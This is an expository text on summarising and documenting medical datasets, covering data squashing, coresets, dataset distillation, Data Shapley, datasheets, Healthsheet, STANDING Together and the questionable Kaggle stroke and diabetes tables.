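Data squashing replaces groups of similar records with a few weighted artificial ones that have the same statistics. For example, the five ordinary lactate levels have a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.5. Two artificial patients with levels of 1.29 and 2.71, each counting as 2.5 people, have the same mean and variance. Keeping the patient at 11.0 as a separate record gives three records in place of six. If the squashed records preserve the means, variances and covariances of all columns, including the outcome, a standard linear regression gives exactly the same result as on the full data. Other models, such as logistic regression, give only approximately the same result.

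A coreset is a small weighted set, usually of real records, on which any model of a given type has nearly the same error as on the full data, for example always within 5%. The weights matter most when an outcome is rare. In the hospital with 50 sepsis stays out of 1,000, the developers could keep all 50 with a weight of 1 and a random 95 of the other 950 with a weight of 10. These 145 records would represent 50 stays with sepsis and 950 without. A model that uses the weights would therefore not overestimate the risk as it would after undersampling, though its estimates would be less certain than with all 1,000 records. This sample is not a true coreset, which would need a more careful choice of records to guarantee a limit on the error.

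### Artificial records optimised for training

Dataset distillation creates artificial records and adjusts them until a model trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the real data. A common version starts with a few random records from each class and passes these and the real data through a neural network. It then changes the artificial records slightly so that the network's average outputs for the two sets move closer together, and repeats this many times. *MedForge* (2025), which proposes distillation for medical centres with limited storage and strict privacy rules, measures the gap with the same MMD that MMD-critic uses. Unlike MMD-critic, which can only choose among real records, distillation can change every number in a record.

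In some recent work on medical images, training on distilled data gave results close to those from training on the full data. *Low-Level Dataset Distillation for Medical Image Enhancement* (2025) distilled CT scans from 48 patients to train networks that sharpen low-resolution images. On two other patients, the image quality was 36.08 decibels, compared with 36.95 after training on all the scans. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so this difference means roughly 22% more squared error. With only two test patients, the difference could be noticeably larger or smaller in other patients.

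Datasets for diagnosis are harder to distil, because a few artificial records have to represent every form of a disease. In *MAPA*, Zhang and Kubo (2026) studied this problem using five sets of 3D scans, including chest CTs and knee MRIs. They distilled compressed versions of the scans, so the space for one chest CT could hold 32 artificial ones. Existing methods match only the average of each class, so their artificial scans clustered in the most common forms and sometimes left out rarer ones.

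Their solution is to divide the real scans of each class into clusters and then spread the artificial scans over the clusters. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) averaged 74.1% over all tests, compared with 69.9% for the best earlier method of this kind, though the improvement was not significant in every test. For COVID-19, an exploratory analysis suggested that the models missed fewer cases in the severity group where they had done worst, without raising more false alarms in healthy people.

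*Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) gives some reason to doubt distillation. It compared small sets of artificial images, distilled from everyday photographs, with selections of real photographs. The distilled sets could compete on a small dataset with few images per class, but their advantage shrank on larger datasets. They were also less representative and less varied, and took much more computation to make. For *High-Order Progressive Trajectory Matching for Medical Image Dataset Distillation* (2025), for example, the researchers first trained 100 networks on the real images, then adjusted the artificial ones until training on them changed a network in similar ways. A hospital that needs only one model would save no computation by using this method.

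Simple methods also do well on tables. *On Learning Representations for Tabular Data Distillation* (2025) compared 11 methods on 23 datasets. One of the most successful used a neural network to convert each row into a more informative set of numbers, and then grouped the rows with ordinary k-means clustering, which represents each group by its average.

The table shows how much of each kind of summary a clinician could read.

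| Method | What the summary contains | Can a clinician read it? |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | Real records, typical and unusual | Yes |
| ProtoDash | Real records with weights | Yes, with an explanation of the weights |
| Coreset | Usually real records with weights, chosen to fit a model | One at a time, but together they may not look typical |
| Data squashing | Artificial records with weights | The numbers, but they belong to no patient |
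| Dataset distillation | Artificial records optimised for training | Often not |

Distilled records are hard to read because the basic methods optimise them for training models, not for realism. A distilled chest X-ray may therefore contain patterns that no real chest would show. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) plotted artificial and real patients together on projection maps, and the arrangement of the artificial patients differed between datasets. Clinicians should not assume the artificial patients are typical cases.

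### Ranking records by their contribution

Another way to choose a few records is to rank them all by how much they help a model. The obvious method is to remove each record in turn, retrain the model and measure the change in performance, but this fails when records overlap. If two records are identical, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both appear worthless.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, propose Data Shapley, which borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a reward among people who earned it together. A record's value is the average improvement it brings when the developers add the records one by one in a random order. For n records, a standard form of the formula is:

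φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S of records that excludes record i. V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, |S| is the number of records in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Exact calculation is usually impossible because 2,000 records have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore average over a limited number of random orders of the records, and stop adding records in each order once performance hardly changes.

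The same formula works for whole hospitals. Suppose a validation set, the separate records used to measure performance, contains three equally common kinds of patient. Hospitals A and B each have data on the first two kinds, and hospital C has data on the third. A model trained on A's data is right for two-thirds of the patients. Adding B's data changes nothing, and adding C's raises the share to 100%. If the developers removed one hospital at a time, A and B would each have a value of 0. With Data Shapley, A adds two-thirds in the three of six possible orders where it comes before B, and nothing in the rest, so its value is 1/3. B's value is also 1/3, as is C's, because C adds 1/3 in every order.

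Ghorbani and Zou used this to value the 22 centres that collected data for UK Biobank, a large health study. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, meaning that its data tended to make the model worse. They suggest that the cause was age. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but at Nottingham it did not differ significantly between people with and without a later diagnosis. Chance is another possible explanation, because the training set had only 3,180 people, about 145 per centre.

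### Finding mislabelled X-rays

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, applied the ranking to 2,000 images from ChestX-ray14, 200 of them labelled as pneumonia. An existing network turned each image into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression predicted pneumonia from these numbers. About 41.5% of the images had a negative value. Three radiologists then relabelled 300 images, and each image's new label was decided by majority vote.

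| Group of 100 images | Wrong labels | Pneumonia label but no pneumonia | Pneumonia but no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest values | 65 | 13 | 52 |
| Highest values | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Checking the lowest-valued images first would therefore find about three times as many errors as checking at random. Confident learning gave a similar advantage on the scanned documents described earlier. Removing the lowest-valued images also improved the model's accuracy.

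All of the 100 most valuable images were labelled as pneumonia, but 22 of these labels were wrong. Those 22 images all showed some other abnormality, such as a mass, which was apparently still useful to a model with few examples of pneumonia. The 500 images used to measure performance also came from ChestX-ray14, so some of their labels were probably wrong too. An image with a correct label could then lose value because it conflicted with those wrong labels.

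Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that changing the validation set can substantially alter the values of the training records. They used one artificial and six real datasets, none of them medical. When they added random noise to the validation set's features, as someone might do to protect privacy, the values moved towards zero and fewer were positive. A hospital that publishes such values should therefore also describe the patients in its validation set.

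Data Shapley is less reliable for choosing a good training set. The example of three hospitals above follows one in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, compares it with a case in which each data owner covers a different kind of patient. All three values are 1/3 in both cases. But if the developers can afford data from only two hospitals, A and B are a poor choice in the first case, while any pair is equally good in the second. Wang and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, choosing between two sets by these values can be no better than guessing. They also show that ranking records by value works well if some are clearly bad and replacing a bad record with a good one never hurts. This helps to explain why Data Shapley can find wrong labels but is inconsistent at selecting data.

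The most valuable records may also be textbook cases. *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection* applied the method to people with mild memory problems. Among those whose condition stayed stable, people without a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease tended to have higher values than people with it, although a doctor might find the stable carriers more interesting.

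### The choice of similarity

According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models*, the choice of prototypes and criticisms depends heavily on how the user measures similarity. Even the units can change which patients count as similar. If age is in years and lactate in mmol/L, a 70-year-old with a lactate of 2 is closer to a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 than to a 73-year-old with a lactate of 2. Most doctors would consider the two patients with normal lactate more alike.

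The scale of the kernel matters too. If the kernel in the lactate example divided the squared distance by 400 instead of 4, all six patients would count as similar, and the prototype would be 3.0. The witness function at 11.0 would be −0.005, the closest to 0 of all six. The extreme patient would then be the last to appear as a criticism without the bonus for variety, but would still come second with it. The data do not determine the right scale, so developers could try several and ask clinicians whether the records that the method treats as similar really are.

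### Rare patients and privacy

A summary with few examples tends to leave out small groups. If ten prototypes have equal weight, each stands for 10% of the records. In the hospital with 1,000 stays, the five minority patients with sepsis make up 0.5%, so they are unlikely to get a prototype. They might not appear as criticisms either if their records resemble those of other patients with sepsis.

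Developers can avoid this by choosing prototypes separately for each outcome and patient group, and reporting each group's size alongside them. This works only for groups they know about. Clustering, as in Zhang and Kubo's method, may find other groups, but a cluster may not correspond to a medical subgroup.

Showing real records also creates a privacy risk. A 34-year-old with a rare disease and an unusual complication may be recognisable without a name, especially to people in the same town. The risk is greatest for criticisms, because the method picks them for being unusual. A hospital could show such records only to staff who already have access to them, or replace exact ages and dates with ranges in a published version.

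Artificial records don't automatically protect patients' privacy. Zhang and Kubo's artificial scans, for example, start as compressed copies of real ones, and some detail from the originals could remain after the changes. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* therefore adds random noise at each step to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one patient's data can affect the result. More noise gives stronger protection but usually makes the artificial records less useful for training.

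### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can now describe the differences between two groups of images in words. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays. It takes 20 random images from each group, and a medical model writes a short report on each one. A language model uses the images and reports to propose differences, such as "more fluid around the lungs". Another model then scores each proposal by how much better it fits one whole group than the other. The system uses the best proposals to zoom in on parts of the images and repeats the process.

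The researchers tested RadDiff on 57 pairs of groups, each with a difference that radiologists had confirmed. Its first description earned 47% of the possible points, with half a point for a partial match. An earlier general-purpose system earned 2%. RadDiff scored 61% on easy pairs and 23% on hard ones. Counting the best of its first five descriptions raised the overall score to 68%, so it helps to read several. RadDiff used a small language model from 2025, and current models might do better. However, every pair in the test had a difference, so the scores don't measure how often RadDiff would report a false difference between two similar groups.

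The descriptions can include details that nobody recorded, which an audit of listed attributes would miss. RadDiff reported more tubes and catheters, and more widespread lung disease, in pneumonia patients who died in hospital than in those who survived. The tubes reflect treatment, like the chest drains in ChestX-ray14, and a model could use them as a shortcut.

In another test, they trained a network to predict patients' race from X-rays, then compared images it confidently classified as White with those it confidently classified as Asian. Many of the reported differences were in the position of tubes and other devices. The researchers conclude that causes other than biology largely explain how such networks recognise race. This conclusion is plausible, but they did not test whether altering the devices changed the predictions.

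The researchers recommend that an expert review the descriptions. As a simple check, a radiologist could count how often the reported finding appears in a new random sample from each group, without knowing which group each image came from. Unchecked descriptions would be a poor basis for the written summaries of training data that some laws require.

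## What should a dataset description contain?

A description of a sepsis dataset, for example, should say why doctors ordered lactate tests, who decided what counted as sepsis and which patients were left out. Software can count the missing values in the lactate column, but it can't work out any of this from the data. The curators who assembled the dataset may know all of this, but unless they write it down, developers elsewhere have to guess.

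### From electronic parts to datasets

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed similar datasheets for machine learning, which had no standard way of describing data. Their 57 questions follow the life cycle of a dataset: why someone created it, what it contains, how people collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how others can obtain it and who maintains it. Users need the answers to decide whether a dataset fits their task, and curators who read the questions before collecting data can still change their plans.

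The researchers tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when those questions had their own section, so the researchers distributed them among the other sections. They also reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. The false "None" under missing values in the description of the Pima data would have been harder to write if the institute had been required to give a number and a reason for each column.

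*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) proposes a standard label, modelled on food packaging, that makes dataset descriptions easier to read. The label combines descriptions with statistics to give developers a quick overview of a dataset before they build anything. The paper warns that it is hard to design one label for every kind of data, and that comparing a dataset with supposed "ground truth" data is risky. For example, a hospital's patients may differ from the census population simply because old people fall ill more often.

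Google's Data Cards, which Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson described in 2022, cover the same subject at several levels of detail for readers with different expertise. A manager might read only that the dataset contains patient records. An engineer might read how the curators removed names, and a reviewer might read why they thought this was enough to protect patients' privacy.

### What medicine adds

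In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted the datasheet to health data after interviewing 21 experts in fields such as medicine, law, ethics and machine learning. Most were especially concerned about unclear information about the data, labels that depend on someone's judgement, and the criteria for including patients. One expert asked whether a dataset defines a heart attack by a blood test or by symptoms, because the choice can leave out women and ethnic minorities.

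The researchers added questions on these subjects:

- **Versions:** Which version does the description cover, and what changed since the last one?
- **Access:** Which languages did the study use, and could people with disabilities take part? A smartphone study of multiple sclerosis may miss patients whose hands shake.
- **Demographics:** Who recorded a patient's ethnicity, the patient or the staff, and for what reason?
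- **Devices:** Which scanner, heart monitor or phone produced the data?
- **Labels:** Do the labels come from a definitive test, such as a biopsy, or from a substitute? If people assigned them, how often did they agree, and how did they settle disagreements?
- **Confounding:** Did the curators record healthy patients on one device and ill patients on another?

Answering the last question would have exposed the main fault in the early COVID-19 X-ray collections, which took their positive and negative images from different sources.

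The interviewees disagreed about whether to ask for the demographics of the research team. Most wanted to keep the question, but one objected that the answer explains why a dataset exists and does little to help interpret the data. The objection seems right for a developer who already has the dataset. The final version also asks about the curators' expertise, which is more useful. If no dermatologist helped to assemble a collection of skin images, a developer has good reason to check the labels.

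Rostamzadeh and colleagues then tried to complete a Healthsheet for three public datasets that they had not created: the intensive care database MIMIC-III, a collection of clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis called MSOAC, and Floodlight, which contains smartphone tests of people with the same disease. They had to search official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. Only MIMIC-III came with summary statistics. For Floodlight, they could only assume that the drug company Roche had paid for the work. They found it especially hard to learn how staff had collected each value, and even for MIMIC-III they couldn't find this out for some fields.

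All the interviewees said they would use a Healthsheet if a dataset came with one. This is weak evidence, because the study didn't test whether a Healthsheet helps anyone choose better data. The three case studies are more convincing, since they show that experienced researchers could not find basic facts about well-known datasets.

### How STANDING Together chose its recommendations

Ten researchers at one company developed Healthsheet. STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability) sought much broader agreement (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*). It used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes in several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals in between.

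The organisers drew up 30 draft items from a review of existing standards and a survey. In the first online round, 194 people from 25 countries voted on them, and 106 completed the second round. A third round, with 71 people, covered only one item, which was added late. An item would be dropped only if at least 75% voted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold.

Twenty-six participants selected the items at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023. They kept an item if at least 70% voted for it, and a vote didn't count if 10% or more abstained. This left 29 of the 32 candidates.

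The online votes therefore show only that no item was overwhelmingly opposed, and some items may have lacked strong support. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought. The comments may have been more valuable than the votes, because the organisers used them to reword the items. Agreement about what curators should document is also not evidence that documenting it leads to better models.

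Eighteen of the items are for curators.

| Subject | Items | What curators should describe |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and purpose | 6 | A summary in plain language; identity and access; reasons for creating the dataset; where the data arose; how the curators sampled and merged them; changes over time |
| Patients | 3 | Groups present and absent; how staff recorded attributes such as ethnicity; groups at risk of worse health |
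| Limits and bias | 6 | General limits; changes to the data; missing values; measurement; exclusion of patients; labels |
| Oversight | 3 | Ethics and law; the role of patients and the public; earlier assessments of bias or social impact |

The other 11 items are for developers and anyone else who uses the data. One is to supply the documentation just described. Six concern groups of patients. Developers should name in advance the groups that a model might harm, explain why the data represent the intended patients, and report any use of attributes such as ethnicity. They should then report performance for each named group, look for other groups in which the model performs badly, and disclose any adjustments they made to change performance across groups. Three cover the dataset's limits, any mismatch between its purpose and the model's, and the results of earlier assessments. The last is a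 plan for managing the remaining risks.

### Groups, missing data, labels and limits

Curators should explain which patient groups they distinguish and why, and name any expected group that is absent. They should also report how many patients are listed as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and whether they merged any categories. If they merge several small ethnic groups into "other", nobody can check whether a model fails for one of those groups.

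Alderman and colleagues want dataset descriptions to give the proportion and nature of missing data and, if known, the causes, especially where these differ between groups. For instance, people in poverty may miss hospital appointments because they can't afford the journey, which leaves more gaps in their records. If the curators filled any gaps, they should explain how and supply the original data too. The review of machine-learning studies showed that researchers rarely report why data are missing.

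The item on labels covers who chose them, how they were created and which are at high risk of bias. The risk is greatest when a label is a proxy for something else. Alderman and colleagues cite an algorithm that was supposed to identify patients who needed more care but had learned to predict their costs. Black patients had historically received fewer resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Checking for missing or impossible values would not have revealed this problem, because the recorded costs could all have been correct. If the dataset description had stated that cost was a proxy for need, readers could at least have objected.

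Measurements can also be less accurate in some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high in people with darker skin. A curator who knows which device the hospital used can warn developers about this.

Alderman and colleagues advise curators to disclose a limitation even when they are unsure whether it matters, and to say so and explain why if they can't meet a recommendation. The researchers want readers to see such admissions as a strength. Not every curator will expect that reaction, and one person interviewed for Healthsheet could imagine wanting to hide a dataset's oddities.

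### Describing the study and judging the data

A hospital that is considering a model may have only the published study to judge it by. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. Its data items apply to both the training data and the test data. Researchers should report the source of the data, why they chose it, how representative it is, the dates, the number and location of the centres, and the criteria for including patients. They should also define the outcome and every input, including how and when staff measured them. The timing of these measurements is essential for spotting leakage, and none of STANDING Together's 18 documentation items covers it so directly.

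A complete description can still show that the data are unsuitable. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) therefore focuses on the content of the data and whether it suits a particular model. Schwabe and colleagues selected 120 publications from 5,408, found 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, and condensed these terms into 15 dimensions in five clusters.

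| Cluster | Dimensions | A question for a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement process | 4 | How often do two doctors disagree about the label? |
| Timeliness | 1 | Do the labels follow the current definition of sepsis? |
| Representativeness | 3 | Are there enough patients with sepsis in each age group? |
| Informativeness | 4 | Does a missing lactate suggest that nobody was worried? |
| Consistency | 3 | Do both laboratories calibrate their machines in the same way? |

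How precise the training data should be depends on how the hospital will use the model. Very precise data can be a disadvantage if measurements on the ward are much noisier, because the model was not trained on such errors.

Schwabe and colleagues don't explain how to measure the dimensions or what level is acceptable, so METRIC is a list of things to consider rather than a test. They also count similar numbers of patients with and without the outcome as a mark of quality, which is debatable because the evidence on class imbalance suggests that the number of cases matters more than their share. The problem in their example, a dataset with only one case of a rare disease, is that it has too few cases.

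### A sepsis dataset described twice

Suppose two hospitals publish a dataset with this description:

> The dataset contains electronic health records of 10,000 hospital stays, with 40 features, including vital signs, laboratory values and diagnosis codes. Sepsis occurred in 5% of stays. We filled in missing values and removed all names.

A curator who followed the standards would add lines like those in the table.

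| Added line | Where the standards call for it | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The stays belong to 7,000 patients, each with a code. | STANDING Together | Putting one patient's stays in both the training and test sets |
| Hospital A supplied 3,000 stays and 300 of the 500 sepsis cases. Hospital B supplied the rest. | Healthsheet | Training a model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease |
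| We left out stays shorter than 24 hours. | STANDING Together, TRIPOD+AI | Assuming that the model works for every patient on arrival |
| The maternity ward keeps separate records, which we did not include. | STANDING Together | Trusting the model on the maternity ward |
| Billing codes define sepsis. Doctors confirmed 150 of 200 positive labels and found 4 missed cases among 400 negative ones. | STANDING Together, Healthsheet | Treating the labels as the truth |
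| Staff assigned the diagnosis codes after discharge. | TRIPOD+AI | Predicting sepsis from codes that don't exist yet |
| Staff measured lactate in 2,000 stays, mostly when a doctor suspected sepsis. We gave the others the median and marked them in a separate column. | STANDING Together | Reading an invented lactate as a measurement |
| Since March 2020, hospital B has measured lactate in every patient with a fever. | STANDING Together | Relying on ordering habits that have changed |

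The second line shows how strong the shortcut could be. Hospital A supplied 60% of the sepsis cases but only 28% of the other stays (2,700 of 9,500), so a model that predicted sepsis from the hospital alone would have an AUROC of 0.66.

The line about labels is the most informative. If the samples are typical, 375 of the 500 positive labels are correct and about 95 of the 9,500 negative ones are wrong. That makes about 470 true cases, or 4.7%, which is close to the published 5%. Comparing the published figure with those from other hospitals would therefore not reveal that a quarter of the positive labels are false and about a fifth of the true cases are labelled as healthy. The estimate of 95 missed cases is rough because the sample contained only four, and the true number in the dataset could plausibly be from about 25 to 240.

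This line also takes the most time. Checking 600 records at five minutes each would take 50 hours of doctors' time. Someone who knows the two hospitals could probably write the other seven lines in an afternoon.

### Are there too many questions?

Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet always takes time to write, and that it may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. Alderman and colleagues expect small teams to struggle most, and they want funders to pay for the work. Documentation saves some time later by answering users' questions. One curator interviewed for Healthsheet received about ten emails a day asking where to find things in the data. But the people who do the work may get little credit, since universities tend to promote researchers for publications rather than for well-described datasets.

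In *Datasheets for Datasets*, the length is also a problem for readers. Chicco, Fabris and Jurman (2025), in *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness*, argue that 57 questions are too many for curators to answer carefully before releasing a dataset, and that users then have trouble finding the important answers. Their alternative has ten questions, based partly on the data requirements of the EU's AI Act. The questions cover:

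1. origin, context and purpose
2. privacy and licence
3. devices, centres and dates
4. the meaning of the variables
5. patient groups
6. possible inaccuracies
7. noise (unwanted disturbance in the measurements)
8. cleaning and labelling
9. a peer-reviewed article about the data
10. open availability under a permanent identifier

Each answer earns between 0 and 1 point. The researchers scored twelve biomedical datasets. The average was 5.86 out of 10, and only five datasets scored above 6. Curators described availability (0.89 on average) and the meaning of the variables (0.85) well, but described inaccuracies (0.18) and noise (0.16) poorly. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, errors and noise share one question out of 57, so a weakness there could easily go unnoticed, which is a good argument for a short list. The second-best score, 7.97, went to a set of heart recordings from 1989, so curators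 could describe data well long before these standards existed.

The total score is less useful than the separate answers, because a dataset could score 9 with no information about inaccuracies. Two of the ten points depend on a published article and open access, so a hospital's private dataset can't earn full marks however well the staff describe it. Scoring also involves a lot of judgement. The two raters' scores correlated at only 0.66 before they discussed their disagreements, and MIMIC-III received full marks for unrestricted availability although access to it is restricted.

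Chicco and colleagues found a worse example in the usability score on Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets. Kaggle doesn't publish how much each item counts towards the score, so the researchers worked it out by comparing datasets that lacked a single item. A cover image adds about 0.59 points out of 10, as much as information about where the data came from.

The Venus questions also cover only 20 of the original 57 and leave out maintenance. A sensible compromise would be to put the ten answers on the first page and the longer description after them.

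### When recording an attribute puts patients at risk

Describing patient groups requires recording which group each patient belongs to, and this can put patients in danger. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries, data about a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. They advise curators to assess such risks and, where necessary, to publish only totals for each group. Even totals can reveal a patient's illness, for example if a small hospital publishes a table of diagnoses by ethnicity and treated only one patient from a particular minority.

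With only totals, developers also can't follow the advice to check whether a model works for a particular group. Totals show how many patients in the dataset belong to the group, but developers need to know which test patients do. Curators could keep the attribute private and compare the groups themselves, using predictions that developers send them, or they could give developers controlled access. For MIMIC-IV, according to Chicco and colleagues, users must complete a training course and sign an agreement before they can download the records.

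### Keeping a description up to date

A description can become outdated within a year of publication. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version of a dataset, but they admit that their questions don't suit data that change constantly. Floodlight, for example, grows whenever a participant completes a test. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest treating a Healthsheet like software documentation, which people revise along with the code.

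Popular datasets are also harder to document because other researchers make their own versions, with new labels or fewer patients. The curators of MIMIC-III can't keep track of all these versions, so Rostamzadeh and colleagues expect the people who create one to describe it, though nobody has to. The faulty disease labels that Bui and colleagues found in an X-ray dataset came from such a reuse of the MIMIC databases.

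A description is easier to update if software can read it. Croissant, a format that the consortium MLCommons released in 2024, stores the description in a file with fixed fields. These cover general facts such as the name and licence, the files that make up the dataset, the columns and their data types, and the role of each part in machine learning, such as which column is the label. A program can then load the data without new code, and a search engine can find datasets with a given feature. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data, and for known biases and limits. The answers in these fields are largely free text, so software can detect when the field for limits is empty but can't check whether an answer of "None" is true.

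Siddik and Pandit (2024), in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, propose a machine-readable format for describing medical datasets. Its 55 fields include the likelihood of several kinds of bias and the laws that apply. They found no real dataset on Kaggle or the similar site Hugging Face with enough documentation to test the format, so they invented examples. Their test therefore shows that the fields can hold the information, but it doesn't show that curators could supply it. Their comparison with earlier formats is also too harsh in listing demographic information as absent from *Datasheets for Datasets*, which includes a question about subgroups by age and gender and their shares of the data.

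### Can software write the description?

Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate datasheets, because the main benefit for curators is having to think about their choices. This is a good reason not to automate the answers about purpose, exclusions and labels, but it hardly applies to the number of missing values in each column, which software can recalculate for every new version of the dataset.

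Zargari Marandi, Frahm and Milojevic (2025) adapted the datasheet to tabular medical data in *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* and added a checklist of 24 requirements. Their software can check 15 of these, such as whether any rows are duplicates and whether each value lies within the range the curators listed for it. People check the other nine by hand and write the rest of the description.

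The automatic checks are only as good as the information people enter. In Zargari Marandi and colleagues' example, the permitted range is 4 to 11 thousand per microlitre for the white-cell count and 0 to 1.5 mg/dL for creatinine. These are roughly the values of healthy people, so a check based on them would flag the results of many patients with sepsis or kidney failure as errors. The checklist also recommends removing extreme values that "do not reflect normal conditions", which risks excluding the sickest patients.

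Language models can also draft the text. Siddik and Pandit mention an earlier tool, DataDoc Analyzer, which uses a language model to find facts about a dataset in the paper that introduced it. Current models could probably take only minutes to search the websites, code and articles that Rostamzadeh and colleagues went through by hand. They would still find the same gaps, because nobody had published how staff collected some of the values in MIMIC-III. A plausible guess would then be worse than a blank, since a reader would have no reason to question it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want a dataset's owners to confirm every entry that someone else has written. The same rule would suit a language model's drafts, provided the model leaves a field empty when it finds no source.

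## How well are medical datasets documented in practice?

Some widely used medical datasets have almost no documentation. In the best-studied case, more than a hundred published models are based on two tables of patient data, one on stroke and one on diabetes, although nobody could establish where the data came from. Both tables are on the data-sharing website Kaggle. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* reports that Kaggle had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, and that many of the most active participants in a recent biomedical challenge knew little about its subject.

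### Two tables of unknown origin

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), came across the tables while looking for data for his thesis. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) checked both tables' documentation against nine data-related items from TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist for prediction studies. QUT (2026) reports that the tables scored 0 out of 9, with no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

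The researchers nevertheless found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models on one or both tables. The studies came from 32 countries, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Most made practical recommendations (67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles).

Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* lists several origins that users of the stroke table supplied themselves. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, and others named the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or the electronic health records of the consulting firm McKinsey. Adrian Barnett, who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that most of these authors were "clearly lying", because they named different sources for the same data. Most of the statements must be wrong, since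 they contradict each other, but an author may have copied an error from an earlier paper in good faith.

A subtler change happens when researchers describe the table in the usual language of medical studies. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (2026) calls it "a retrospective cohort". The term means a group of real patients whom researchers followed through past records, so a reader would have no reason to doubt that the patients exist.

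### What simple checks revealed

Retraction Watch reports that the tables contained thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Gibson said that anyone who did basic checks would have seen instantly that the data did not look real.

The small number of missing values is suspicious. *Separation-like irregularity* mentions missing values in only one of the stroke table's ten predictors, BMI. Someone could have deleted incomplete rows from real data or filled in missing values, and a category such as "unknown" can hide others. A description would normally report such changes, but neither table has one that does.

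Duplicates are harder to interpret because two patients can have identical records by chance. A table of 100,000 patients contains about 5 billion pairs. If the chance that two patients agree on every recorded value is one in a million, about 5,000 pairs will match. This can happen when a table has only a few columns with coarse values, such as ages in whole years and yes/no answers. It is much less likely when glucose is recorded to two decimal places and BMI to one, as in the stroke table.

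These checks can therefore show that something is wrong, but not what happened. The February 2026 preprint of Gibson and colleagues' paper, quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup* (2026), described the data as "likely to be simulated or fabricated". The abstract of the published version concludes only that nobody could verify the data's authenticity. The difference matters because someone may have generated the tables for teaching, without intending to deceive.

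Barnett found problems in a third Kaggle dataset without using statistics. Its folder named "droopy" supposedly contains photographs of 1,024 different people who had had a stroke. Barnett recognised Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, several of them more than once. A reverse image search showed that many of the other pictures were of people with Bell's palsy, a facial weakness that is not caused by a stroke. The uploader had marked the photographs as educational, but researchers still used them for a model meant to detect strokes in real time. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in December 2025 and later added a warning to it.

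### Explaining a model built on the stroke table

Post-hoc explanations don't reveal this kind of fault. *Explainable and Interpretable Model for the Early Detection of Brain Stroke* (2024) uses two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, to explain individual predictions from combinations of decision trees trained on the Kaggle stroke table.

SHAP takes the difference between one patient's predicted risk and the average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. It uses the same rule from game theory as Data Shapley, with inputs in place of records. For example, if the average risk is 5% and a patient's risk is 20%, SHAP might attribute 11 of the 15 percentage points to age and 4 to glucose. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the patient's record, records how the predictions change, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions for similar patients.

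In one of the explained predictions, the model predicted no stroke for a 38-year-old with a BMI of 27.7, an average glucose level of 77.35 and no high blood pressure or heart disease. A doctor would probably find this reasonable and accept an explanation based on the person's age and blood pressure, although nobody knows whether the record describes a real person.

Neither an accurate model nor a plausible explanation is evidence that the patients in the table are real. If someone generated the table from a formula in which the risk of stroke rises with age, a model could learn the formula and predict the held-out rows well, and SHAP would correctly rank age first. The explanation would also agree with medical knowledge, because the person who wrote the formula had used that knowledge.

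The reported accuracy of 96.97% is not very informative either, because always predicting "no stroke" would be right for 95.1% of the people in the stroke table. Unless the researchers balanced the test records first, the model improved on that by less than two percentage points.

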